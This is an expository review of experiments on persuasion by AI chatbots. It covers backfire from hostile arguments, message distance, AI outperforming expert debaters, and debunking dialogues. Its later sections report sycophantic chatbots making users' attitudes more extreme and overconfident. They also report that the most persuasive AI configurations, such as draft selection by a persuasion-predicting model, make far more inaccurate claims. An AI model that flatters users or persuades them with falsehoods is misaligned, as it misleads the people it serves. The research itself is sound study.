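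The argument about the main aim is reasonable. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Research identifies factors that make correcting misinformation about science more successful*, the results led Chan to recommend detailed corrections and more effort to familiarize audiences with the topic. That advice doesn't depend on the overall average. The argument about bias is weaker, because two opposite biases can cancel on a graph while both remain in the data, and an average of two different quantities is hard to interpret even when it is balanced. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025) confirmed the main results in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, but rerunning the analysis can't show whether the average measures anything useful. A false claim may keep some influence after a correction, but that isn't evidence that the correction backfired.

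### Arguments against a person's most important position

Velez and Liu wanted to test people's most important convictions, so they asked participants to name a political issue they cared deeply about and state their position. GPT-3, an earlier language model from OpenAI, turned each answer into a one-sentence statement and wrote arguments about it. Participants named 66 topics, and none accounted for more than a quarter of the answers.

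In experiment 1, 1,782 people each read four one-sentence arguments and wrote down their thoughts about each. The arguments all supported the reader's position, all opposed it, or were evenly split. Some participants were told to set their feelings aside, while others were told not to worry about accuracy and to think about what each statement meant to them. People who read opposing arguments criticized them more, but they held their positions just as strongly afterwards as people who read supporting ones. The only significant difference was that, among people told not to worry about accuracy, those who read arguments on both sides ended up 0.88 points less certain, on a 0 to 100 scale, than those who read only supporting arguments.

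This experiment had little chance of detecting backfire. Average certainty was already 97 out of 100 before anyone read an argument, and 71 percent of participants had chosen the maximum, so certainty had little room to rise. In addition, the comparison group read arguments in favour of its own views. If those arguments made people more certain, they could have hidden a similar effect of the opposing arguments.

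Experiment 2 put a week between the first ratings and the arguments, so that participants would feel less pressure to repeat their earlier answers. It also measured certainty with seven questions instead of one. Of the 1,313 people who returned, 1,137 received usable arguments about their most important issue. Again, the strength of their positions didn't change. Among those asked to be accurate, certainty fell by 0.17 points on a 9-point scale after opposing arguments and 0.18 after mixed ones, compared with supporting arguments. Velez and Liu found that supporting arguments had not made people surer.

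These were entrenched views by most standards. About three quarters of participants had held them for more than four years, and 81 percent gave the same strength rating a week later, compared with 44 percent for an issue they cared less about. Participants also rated opposing arguments as weaker, especially on the issue they cared about most. They showed the biases that Taber and Lodge described, but their views did not become more extreme.

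The next three experiments used whole paragraphs and compared them with unrelated texts. In experiment 3, GPT-3 wrote a passionate but civil rebuttal for participants drawn from a pool of 2,000. In experiment 4, with 2,017 people, Velez and Liu told it to use emotional language to attack what the person had said. Someone who wanted free public college read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts". In experiment 5, they randomly assigned 1,922 people to a civil argument, a hostile one or an unrelated text.

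Experiments 4 and 5 also used new measures that left more room for scores to rise. *Defence* is how willing people are to stand up for their position, for instance in a public interview or a campus speech. *Extremity* is how willing they are to make sacrifices for it. In experiment 4, only 13 percent of participants scored the maximum on defence, and fewer than 1 percent did on extremity.

| Experiment | Argument | Measure | Effect | Standard error |
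|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Civil | Strength of position (1 to 7) | −0.51 | 0.09 |
| 4 | Hostile | Defence | +0.19 | 0.07 |
| 4 | Hostile | Extremity | +0.18 | 0.06 |
| 5 | Civil | Defence | −0.22 | 0.09 |
| 5 | Civil | Extremity | +0.09 | 0.07 |
| 5 | Hostile | Defence | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| 5 | Hostile | Extremity | +0.20 | 0.07 |

The half-point drop in experiment 3 is large for a single paragraph. The most politically knowledgeable third of participants moved further than the least knowledgeable third, although Taber and Lodge's theory predicts that knowledge helps people resist. But the participants came from Lucid, the supplier with less attentive respondents, and their answers varied far more than in experiment 2. Some may not have held their stated position very firmly. Most also started at the top of the scale, so their ratings could not rise.

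Experiment 4 is the clearest evidence of backfire, since people who read the attack ended up further from its position than people who read something unrelated. The rise in extremity was about half the gap between the most and least politically knowledgeable people in the control group. However, Velez and Liu changed both the tone and the measures after experiment 3, so we can't tell from experiment 4 alone whether hostility made the difference.

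Experiment 5 compared hostile and civil arguments on the same measures, but its results are less clear. Hostile arguments again made people's views more extreme, but this time did not make people more willing to defend them. Civil arguments made people less willing to defend their views and had no significant effect on how extreme those views were.

Velez and Liu conclude that vitriolic arguments were "uniquely polarizing", which slightly overstates these results. On extremity, the hostile argument's effect was only 0.11 points larger than the civil one's. If the groups were about the same size, the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.07, so chance could explain it. The evidence that tone matters is stronger for defence, where the two arguments differed by 0.20 points. But that difference arose because the civil argument made people less willing to defend their position, while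 the hostile one left them about as willing as if they had read nothing relevant.

It is also somewhat unclear what rose on the new measures, because someone who has just been insulted may be more willing to speak up or make sacrifices for a cause without being more certain that the cause is right. Velez and Liu suggest that people may simply answer aggression with aggression.

Participants in all five experiments read arguments rather than having a dialogue. They couldn't change what came next by replying, and they learned only afterwards that a language model had written the arguments. The debunking dialogues of Costello and colleagues were conversations, but they were about conspiracy theories rather than the policies people care about most.

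Hostility could be a smaller or larger problem in a conversation than in a written paragraph. An AI can apologize and rephrase when someone takes offence. But it can also keep contradicting a person for several rounds, which a believer may take as an attack however polite the AI is. To test these possibilities, researchers could randomly assign people to a civil or a hostile AI that argues about the issue they care about most, then ask them how hostile it seemed.

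## Whether a larger gap helps or hinders an AI that argues

The gap between a person and a message can be wide because either the person or the message takes an unusual position. An AI that always argues for 0 is 90 points from someone at 90 and 60 points from someone at 60. Researchers could also produce both gaps among people who all start at 90 by having the AI argue for 0 in some conversations and for 30 in others.

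Researchers can assign the AI's position at random, but not the person's. People at 90 probably also care more about the issue than people at 60, and may know more about it, so if they respond differently, distance may not be the reason. Social judgment theory describes how one person responds depending on where a message falls in their latitudes. Bochner and Insko's sleep experiment varied the message, but in most AI experiments, the AI argues for the same position with everyone, and researchers compare people who started with different views.

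### How room to move imitates an effect of distance

Suppose an AI argues for a policy, and its arguments are equally likely to work on anyone. Half of the people it talks to raise their support by 30 points, or to 100 if they started above 70. The other half don't move. A human persuader also moves half of the people, but by only 16 points, with the same limit of 100.

| Starting support | Distance from 100 | Average rise with the AI | Average rise with the human | AI's lead |
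|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| 80 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 95 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

With the AI, people who started at 30 moved six times as far as people who started at 95, although the arguments were equally convincing to both groups. The AI's lead over the human also grows the further people start from the position being argued, because people who already support it have too little room left on the scale for the AI's advantage to show.

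A control group accounts for regression to the mean but doesn't solve this problem, because people at 95 have only 5 points left in either group.

### AI against expert human persuaders

The largest study to report results by starting position, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with unusually persuasive people. It included four experiments with 18,978 typed conversations. Three, with 16,088 of the conversations, concerned political attitudes, and the fourth concerned donations to charity.

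In the attitude experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then talked with an AI or a human who argued for the proposal, or with a chatbot about something unrelated to politics. The median persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether the persuader was human.

The human persuaders came from four groups: ordinary people recruited online, roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a persuasion tournament, debaters, and canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals by vote, did about eight hours of paid research, and earned a bonus that depended on how persuasive they were. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations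 in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Adding the last two columns gives the AI's own average effect, about 13 points more support than in the control group.

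Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards the debaters made about 50% more checkable claims, but they were only 1 point more persuasive, which could be chance. The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were.

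Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies worked better. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The capped AI argued for the same proposals as the uncapped one, so something about the length or speed of its replies must explain the 4.2 points it lost, rather than message discrepancy. The researchers changed both at once, so this comparison can't separate their effects. It would be useful to know whether the cap reduces the AI's persuasive effect more among opponents, who may have more objections for it to answer.

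Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders. Some people would cross the middle of the scale by chance, so the difference between the AI and the humans is more informative than the 48 percent alone. The figure also combines people who needed to move very different distances. If 50 is the dividing line, someone who starts at 45 needs to move only 6 points to count as converted, while someone who starts at 5 needs to move 46. Even so, such a high conversion rate is hard to reconcile with a general rule that arguments far from people's own views push them further away.

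The AI's lead over human persuaders also depended on how much people initially agreed with the proposal. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, where people were less favourable than three quarters of participants, and 3.7 points at the 75th. These figures are differences between the AI's effects and the humans', and several patterns could produce them. For instance, the AI might have moved both groups by 14 points, while humans moved the less favourable group by 5.3 and the more favourable group by 10.3. A larger gap would then have made the humans less persuasive without affecting the AI. Or the AI might have moved the two groups by 18 and 8 points, and the humans by 9.3 and 4.3, in which case both the AI and the humans would have been more persuasive when the gap was larger.

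Hackenburg and colleagues say the pattern may partly arise because people who already agreed had less room to change. The invented table above shows that this limit could produce a similar pattern even if the size of the gap had no effect. The result therefore shows that AI is an especially good substitute for a human when the audience is sceptical, but not that a wider gap makes either of them more persuasive.

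### When the AI argues against the person

An AI that agrees with someone is closer to their position than one that argues the opposite, so comparing the two gives some information about distance. But the comparison also changes the direction of the argument.

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked some Americans to argue for their own view of a political issue and others to play devil's advocate, with an AI always arguing the opposite side. People who defended their own view therefore heard arguments against it, while the devil's advocates heard an articulate AI defend what they really believed. Arguing for one's own view led to more moderate opinions immediately afterwards. Because the AI opposed those participants, this result doesn't show that an AI can moderate people's opinions by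 taking their side.

The difference in opinion change was modest, at a fifth of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.20). People who argued their own view against the AI moved further toward the other side than people who defended it in an essay (*d* = 0.43), though only 58 of the 527 participants wrote essays of either kind. Zhu and colleagues had expected playing devil's advocate to change opinions more than defending one's own view, because it had reduced polarization in classroom debates. They had also expected a combative AI to backfire when people defended their own views, but it did about as well as a collaborative one.

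The experiment can't isolate the effect of the AI's position because the person's task changed with it. Thinking up arguments for the other side might change someone's mind, or might be so awkward that it stops them from listening. Separating the effect of the task from that of the AI's position would take more groups, in which the person and the AI both argue for the person's view or both argue against it. In addition, about 17 percent of the devil's advocates failed to argue against their own view, which probably made the two groups more alike.

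Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, ran two experiments with 1,035 Americans in which an AI either opposed the participant's most polarized view or chatted about something non-political. The people it opposed ended up with less extreme views. Some of the opposing chatbots were firm and direct, while others acknowledged the person's view and asked questions. The more receptive style made people feel warmer toward human opponents and more willing to talk with them again.

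Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, compared chatbots that opposed people, agreed with them or gave both sides. The opposing chatbot led to the largest changes of opinion but was trusted less. This is weak evidence because the study had only 83 participants in three groups. After using the chatbot, participants also discussed the issue with another person, who may have influenced them.

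### Whether agreement makes people more extreme

Under the linear rule, an AI that agrees with someone should change their view little. If someone whose rating is 80 moves a tenth of the way toward the AI's position, an AI that argues for 100 raises the rating by 2 points, while one that argues for 0 lowers it by 8.

One experiment found roughly this asymmetry in people's confidence. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed GPT-4 to strengthen participants' stated views, weaken them, or talk about something non-political. Among 1,968 people, conversations on issues such as housing and immigration lowered confidence, but the researchers found no evidence that they raised it. Sevi and Mekik's *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It* summarizes what appears to be the same project more cautiously. It reports that GPT-4 "more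 reliably" reduced confidence than strengthened it, and that the reduction was about 4 points.

Steve Rathje and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Talking with a sycophantic chatbot, one that is overly agreeable and validating, made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking with chatbots that challenged them made their attitudes less extreme and less certain.

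Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 people either discussed cats and dogs or discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, was told to validate them, or was told to question them. The second added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third separated validation from facts and found that one-sided facts were mainly responsible for the change in attitudes, while people's enjoyment came from validation.

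Part of the disagreement could come from measuring different things. Confidence is how sure someone is, and extremity is how far their position is from the middle. A person can go from moderate to strong support for gun control without becoming any surer. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) draws a related distinction between switching sides and becoming more or less convinced. Researchers miss the second kind of change if they record only which side people are on. But Rathje and colleagues also measured certainty, and it rose, so the difference between extremity and confidence can't explain that result.

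A better explanation is that agreement has a small effect that only some experiments detect. If the 1,968 people were divided equally among the three conversations and their confidence ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. The researchers would then miss a true rise of 2 points more often than they would find it. People who were already nearly certain also couldn't have become much more confident.

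The evidence that agreement strengthens views is also uneven. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes from standard models, and that models told to agree or disagree shifted attitudes only sometimes. But Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* describes an experiment in which a chatbot that backed an American voter's own candidate strengthened that voter's preference. A chatbot backing Kamala Harris also moved Trump supporters almost 4 points in her favour, and one backing Trump moved Harris supporters more than 2 points in his. It is therefore too broad to say that agreement does not strengthen views.

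Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether ordinary AI advice pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they leaned, and then either talked with an AI or decided without one. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no conversation. When the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, people converged less, but they still didn't end up significantly further apart than without AI.

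Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 percent expected AI to push people apart. People likely converged because the AI still raised arguments on the other side, and they converged more when it raised a larger share of such arguments. An AI that sounds agreeable may therefore be arguing for something less extreme than the person wants. The result is weaker evidence about entrenched views, because participants had only just read about most of these decisions when they stated their leaning.

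### Experiments that change what the AI argues for

A few experiments randomly assign the AI's side to people across the political spectrum. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes one that gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral AI, so a Republican was as likely as a Democrat to get the liberal one. But each AI had one political slant, so the distance between its views and a person's still depended on that person's own views.

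Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used this kind of design and reported backfire in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. They had 336 Americans discuss military spending with a chatbot that argued for an increase, argued for a decrease, or stayed neutral. They write that over half of liberals resisted the chatbot that argued for an increase, and that a third of conservatives resisted the one that argued for a decrease.

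The comparison with the neutral chatbot doesn't support this. Among liberals, 37 percent moved toward higher spending after talking with the chatbot that argued for it, compared with 13 percent after the neutral one. The "over half" who resisted are mostly people who didn't change their answer, which was even more common with the neutral chatbot (74 percent). Among conservatives, 12 of 35 favoured an increase after the chatbot had argued for a decrease, compared with 9 of 35 after the neutral one, a difference that could easily be chance. Wise and colleagues write that eight of those 12 had actually chosen a lower rating and wanted more money for things such as healthcare or infrastructure.

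Research on written text suggests that a larger gap can make persuasion harder. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* covers a study in which AI summaries of historical events, written with a conservative slant, made readers' opinions more conservative, but mainly among those who already leaned that way. Room to move can't explain this, since liberals had more room to become conservative. The discounted rule can, because it allows a nearby message to work better than a distant one. Identity can also explain it, if liberals recognized the slant as the other side's.

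The experiment that comes closest to testing whether the size of the gap matters is *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025). It asked 811 Americans how much their country should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to win). People who chose 4, the current level, could not take part. The AI then tried to move everyone else toward 4, using checked arguments suited to their side.

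Compared with a control chatbot, the AI brought people 0.39 of a scale point closer to the middle. Most people didn't change their answer, wherever they had started. Those who strongly favoured helping Ukraine were more likely to moderate their position. The most extreme people at both ends sometimes moved all the way to the middle, and were similarly likely to do so. The size of the move again depends partly on the room available, since someone who starts at 7 can move three points before reaching the middle, at 4, and someone who starts at 5 can move only one.

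The control chatbot may also have inflated the AI's measured advantage. Although Walter calls it neutral, it was instructed to validate people's opinions and leave them more confident, which could have discouraged them from moderating their views. A second experiment, on immigration, compared the AI with human persuaders and a written list of arguments, and found no significant difference among the three. That experiment had no group without persuasion, so some of the movement toward the middle could have been regression to the mean, especially because people who started in the middle were excluded.

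Walter's AI gives everyone the same moderate target, while the debunking dialogues of Costello and colleagues give everyone an extreme one. Randomly assigning people to a moderate or an extreme target on the same issue would properly test the effect of distance, but it is hard to find an AI experiment that has done this.

### An experiment that could separate the rules

Such an experiment needs an issue on which an AI can honestly defend many positions. One possibility is how many immigrants a country should admit, on a scale from none (0) through the current number (50) to no limit (100). The researchers could recruit only people close to 70, so that differences in starting position don't affect the comparison. These people would have room to move 30 points away from the AI's position, so a ceiling effect wouldn't hide a backfire. They needn't be lukewarm, since people can hold a moderate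 position passionately.

A week before the conversation, participants would mark which positions from 0 to 100 they find acceptable and which they find objectionable. They would also rate how important the issue is to them. The researchers would then randomly assign them to an AI that argues for 60, 45, 30 or 0, or to a conversation about something unrelated.

The table gives the change toward the AI's position that each rule predicts for someone at 70. It uses the same invented settings as before, in which people move a tenth of the distance under the linear and threshold rules. The threshold rule's predictions differ between a tolerant person, who accepts positions up to 30 points away and rejects those beyond 60, and a strict person, whose limits are 15 and 35.

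| AI argues for | Distance | Linear | Discounted | Threshold, tolerant person | Threshold, strict person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | +1.0 | +3.4 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 45 | 25 | +2.5 | +4.6 | +2.5 | 0 |
| 30 | 40 | +4.0 | +4.0 | 0 | −4.0 |
| 0 | 70 | +7.0 | +2.1 | −7.0 | −7.0 |

An experiment that tests only one distance may be unable to tell the linear and discounted rules apart. They make the same prediction at 40 points, but their predictions differ by almost 5 points at 70. The most direct test of the latitudes, however, is at 40 points, because the tolerant and strict participants start in the same place and hear the same argument. If they respond alike, measuring latitudes adds nothing to knowing the distance.

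The experiment could also settle a disagreement between mathematical models of social judgment theory. Allahverdyan and Galstyan take the theory to mean that persuasion is strongest in the latitude of noncommitment. *Social Judgment Theory Based Model On Opinion Formation, Polarization And Evolution* (2013) assumes nearly the reverse, that a message in the middle of this range has little chance of changing anyone's mind. For the tolerant person, an AI arguing for 30 falls in that range. The same paper also discusses contrast, the tendency to see a distant message as even more distant, and calls it perhaps the most controversial part of the theory. Asking participants afterwards what position they think the AI defended would show whether contrast occurs.

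Keeping the arguments equally good is the hardest part. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy dialogues, holds the content constant in some conditions and changes only the framing, for example by telling participants that the AI will try to persuade them or by presenting the conversation as a debate. Similarly, the AI here could use the same list of checked facts about wages, public budgets and integration in every conversation and change only its recommendation. If people respond to the facts alone, as the view that evidence moves everyone suggests, the four recommendations should shift views by about the same amount. If involvement determines how much people move, those who care most should move least, whichever position the AI defends.

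The same facts may still support a small cut in immigration better than a complete ban. Before the experiment, people without strong views could rate how well the facts support each recommendation. If the ban scored much worse, its failure to persuade could be due to the weaker argument rather than the larger gap between the ban and participants' views. The researchers would then need a different issue or a narrower range of positions.

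The experiment would also have to be large. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 4-point difference between two groups 80% of the time takes about 390 people per group, or nearly 2,000 for all five groups. Detecting a 4-point difference in effect between tolerant and strict people takes about four times as many, nearly 8,000 in total. That is expensive but feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues collected twice as many conversations about political attitudes, although from only about 4,000 people.

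## What in the dialogue changes minds, and whether it favours the truth

At least three features of the AI's reply about Prince Charles's remarriage could have persuaded the participant who suspected that someone had killed Princess Diana. The reply contained a fact, addressed the participant's own reason for the suspicion, and came politely from a machine with no obvious stake in the matter. Whether AI persuasion favours the truth depends partly on which of these matters most. An AI that argues for something true should have an advantage if people respond to good evidence, but it may have none if they respond to anything that looks like evidence.

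### Taking the facts away

*Just the Facts* tested eight versions of the debunking dialogue on 1,297 people. GPT-4 still reduced belief when it was brief, when participants knew it was trying to change their minds, when they had to debate it, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed only when it tried to persuade people without giving any counterevidence. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited its rational, evidence-based approach.

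The experiment was too small to show that the other changes made no difference. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 160 people. If changes in belief had a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. Brevity or a debate could therefore have reduced the effect by a few points without the experiment detecting it. An AI that can't give counterevidence also can't properly answer a person's reasons, so the result shows that the dialogue needs facts, but not that any relevant facts would work.

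Facts also seem to matter in elections. Hause Lin and colleagues had AI argue for candidates before the 2024 election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) reports that the American experiment had 2,306 participants, who knew the AI would try to persuade them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by around 2 to 3 points out of 100. Conversations about policies worked better than those about personality. Of the 27 persuasive strategies the AI used, supplying factual information was among the best predictors of success.

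This last finding could be misleading, because an AI may use more facts with people who are already open to them. But *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* also reports that an AI was much less persuasive when Lin and colleagues told it to make no factual claims. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the AI moved people by more than 10 points. Voters probably knew far less about this measure than about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, so more of what the AI told them would have been new.

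### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of possible causes. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. Everyone outside the control groups then talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for the position. The positions came from a politically balanced set of 707. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid.

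The table gives the gain from each change to the AI, next to how far the AI moved people without that change.

| Change to the AI | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Ten times as much computing in the initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Sending the most promising of several draft replies (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
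| Sending the most promising of several draft replies (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The gain from more computing is a projection from the trend across all the models. Among commercial models alone, the researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in the further training OpenAI gave them. That difference in training changed persuasiveness by more than the projected gain from a model ten times larger.

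The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 drafts and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign therefore wouldn't need one of the largest models to persuade people this well. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations brought no significant gain.

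The researchers also randomly assigned the AI one of eight strategies. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best. Telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values and describing what other people think were less effective. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use evidence and fewer than 10 otherwise. At that rate, the difference would correspond to at least 4.5 points.

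However, Hackenburg and colleagues assigned strategies at random, not numbers of facts. An AI that gives more evidence may also write more or sound more expert, and either could make it more persuasive. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but plausible values ranged from 0.09 to 0.99. The later contest with elite debaters doesn't isolate the effect of facts either, because the cap that removed the AI's lead limited both the length and the speed of its replies.

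### A person's traits and a person's reasons

Information about the person produced only a tiny gain, although Costello and colleagues think their debunking dialogues work because the AI tailors its evidence to each believer. Perhaps "tailoring" means different things in different experiments.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested messages tailored to people's traits. They ran one experiment with 1,862 Americans on immigration and another with 1,819 on how schools should handle controversial topics. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position, except in the control group, where it discussed board games. Some participants read a generic message, while others read one tailored to traits such as their age, religion, income and party. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation with the AI. In one group, the AI gave arguments.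 In the other, it used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change.

Most of these approaches moved people by 2.5 to 4 points. The exception was motivational interviewing, which had no clear effect on attitudes to immigration. Neither tailoring nor conversation worked noticeably better than the generic message, and the experiments were large enough to detect an advantage of about 2 points.

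An AI can respond to someone's view better if it knows their reasons than if it knows only their traits. Suppose two retired women in Ohio are both Catholic, vote Republican and want less immigration. One thinks immigrants lower wages, and the other thinks they overcrowd the local hospital. An AI that knows only their traits would write them the same message. An AI that asks why they want less immigration could give one woman evidence about wages and the other evidence about hospitals, just as the AI in the debunking dialogues responds to the evidence each believer gives.

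Tailoring messages to people's traits also helps only if different kinds of people respond differently to the same message. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers dispute this assumption. If Coppock is right that information changes most groups' views by similar amounts, a campaign gains little from sending each group a different argument.

However, the distinction between traits and reasons can't explain everything. In one personalization test, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI the participant's starting position and their written explanation of it. Knowing these reasons should have helped a lot, but none of the study's personalization methods added more than 1 point.

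A defender of tailoring can reply that the comparison group's AI could also read what people wrote during the conversation. If someone's first message mentioned hospitals, the AI could address that in its first reply. The experiment would then show only that learning a person's reasons a few minutes earlier adds little. Policy arguments may also need less tailoring than arguments about conspiracy theories. Many people oppose a tax for the same few reasons, whereas most of the claims believers made in the antisemitism experiment came from only one person each.

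If this reply is right, conversations should also beat fixed messages, since a fixed message can't respond to objections. Hackenburg and colleagues found that they did, by 41 to 52 percent, but Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage. The conversations in Argyle's study lasted a few minutes at most and used an older model, which may explain the difference.

Researchers could test whether it helps to address a person's own reasons by having an AI answer either those reasons or the reasons of another believer in the same theory, with the same number of facts in both conversations. If the two worked equally well, the amount of information would matter more than its fit to the person.

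### Who seems to be speaking, and how

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether people accept facts from an AI because they think a machine is impartial, or because admitting a mistake to it is less embarrassing. They told some of their 955 participants that they were talking with an AI and others that it was an expert, and gave the AI either a neutral or a more human-like style. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on average, and belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference.

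Many participants suspected that the label was false. Among those told they were talking with an expert, 21 percent later suspected an AI, while 45 percent described the speaker in terms that implied a human. The rest wrote too little to tell. But people who suspected an AI changed their minds about as much as those who thought they had talked with a human.

A newer experiment, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), found that the label does matter, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. Participants discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when they knew they were talking with an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought they were talking with a person, such as a journalist or a student. Participants also considered the supposed human more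 neutral and less threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds.

The gap may be overstated because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking with a human. Such people may be harder to persuade, and the researchers removed them from only one group, leaving roughly 180 people in it. If the 87 had been included and none had changed their minds at all, the effect of the supposed human would have been about 9 points, only slightly more than that of the acknowledged AI. But that extreme case is unlikely, because the excluded people started with similar levels of belief.

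Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be warier of AI when their health is at stake, or that public attitudes to chatbots have worsened since the earlier experiment. Neither experiment suggests that debunking works because people trust machines more than humans. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis of 121 older experiments in which AI and human speakers had similar effects on attitudes.

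An AI's reputation can still make its arguments less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the consensus view of economists and persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. A believer who thinks liberals program all chatbots may therefore discount facts that would have persuaded them if they had come from another source.

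A gentle manner doesn't seem to substitute for facts. Motivational interviewing often had the weakest effects in the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, who told the AI not to introduce new arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues tested deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the person's views before arguing. Deep canvassing did worse than telling the AI to be as persuasive as possible. It does, however, avoid the risk that hostile arguments make people's views more extreme.

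### More persuasive and less accurate

If facts persuade people, the most persuasive AI might also be the most accurate. To check this, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI with web access rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from their study's conversations. On a sample, its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81 percent of all the claims as more accurate than not.

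The changes that made an AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 percent. That version was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the open models, choosing the draft reply judged most likely to persuade reduced accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

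Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what an AI could do with the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training.

| | Average AI | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Change in opinion, people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | about 26 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
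| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and seven in the most persuasive kind. The number of accurate claims also rose, from about five to sixteen, but someone talking with the AI would have no easy way to tell which claims were accurate.

The falsehoods may be a side effect of making so many claims rather than the reason the AI persuades. An AI that needs 25 supporting facts is more likely to run out of good ones than an AI that needs five. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, though this is weak evidence because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, conversations with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

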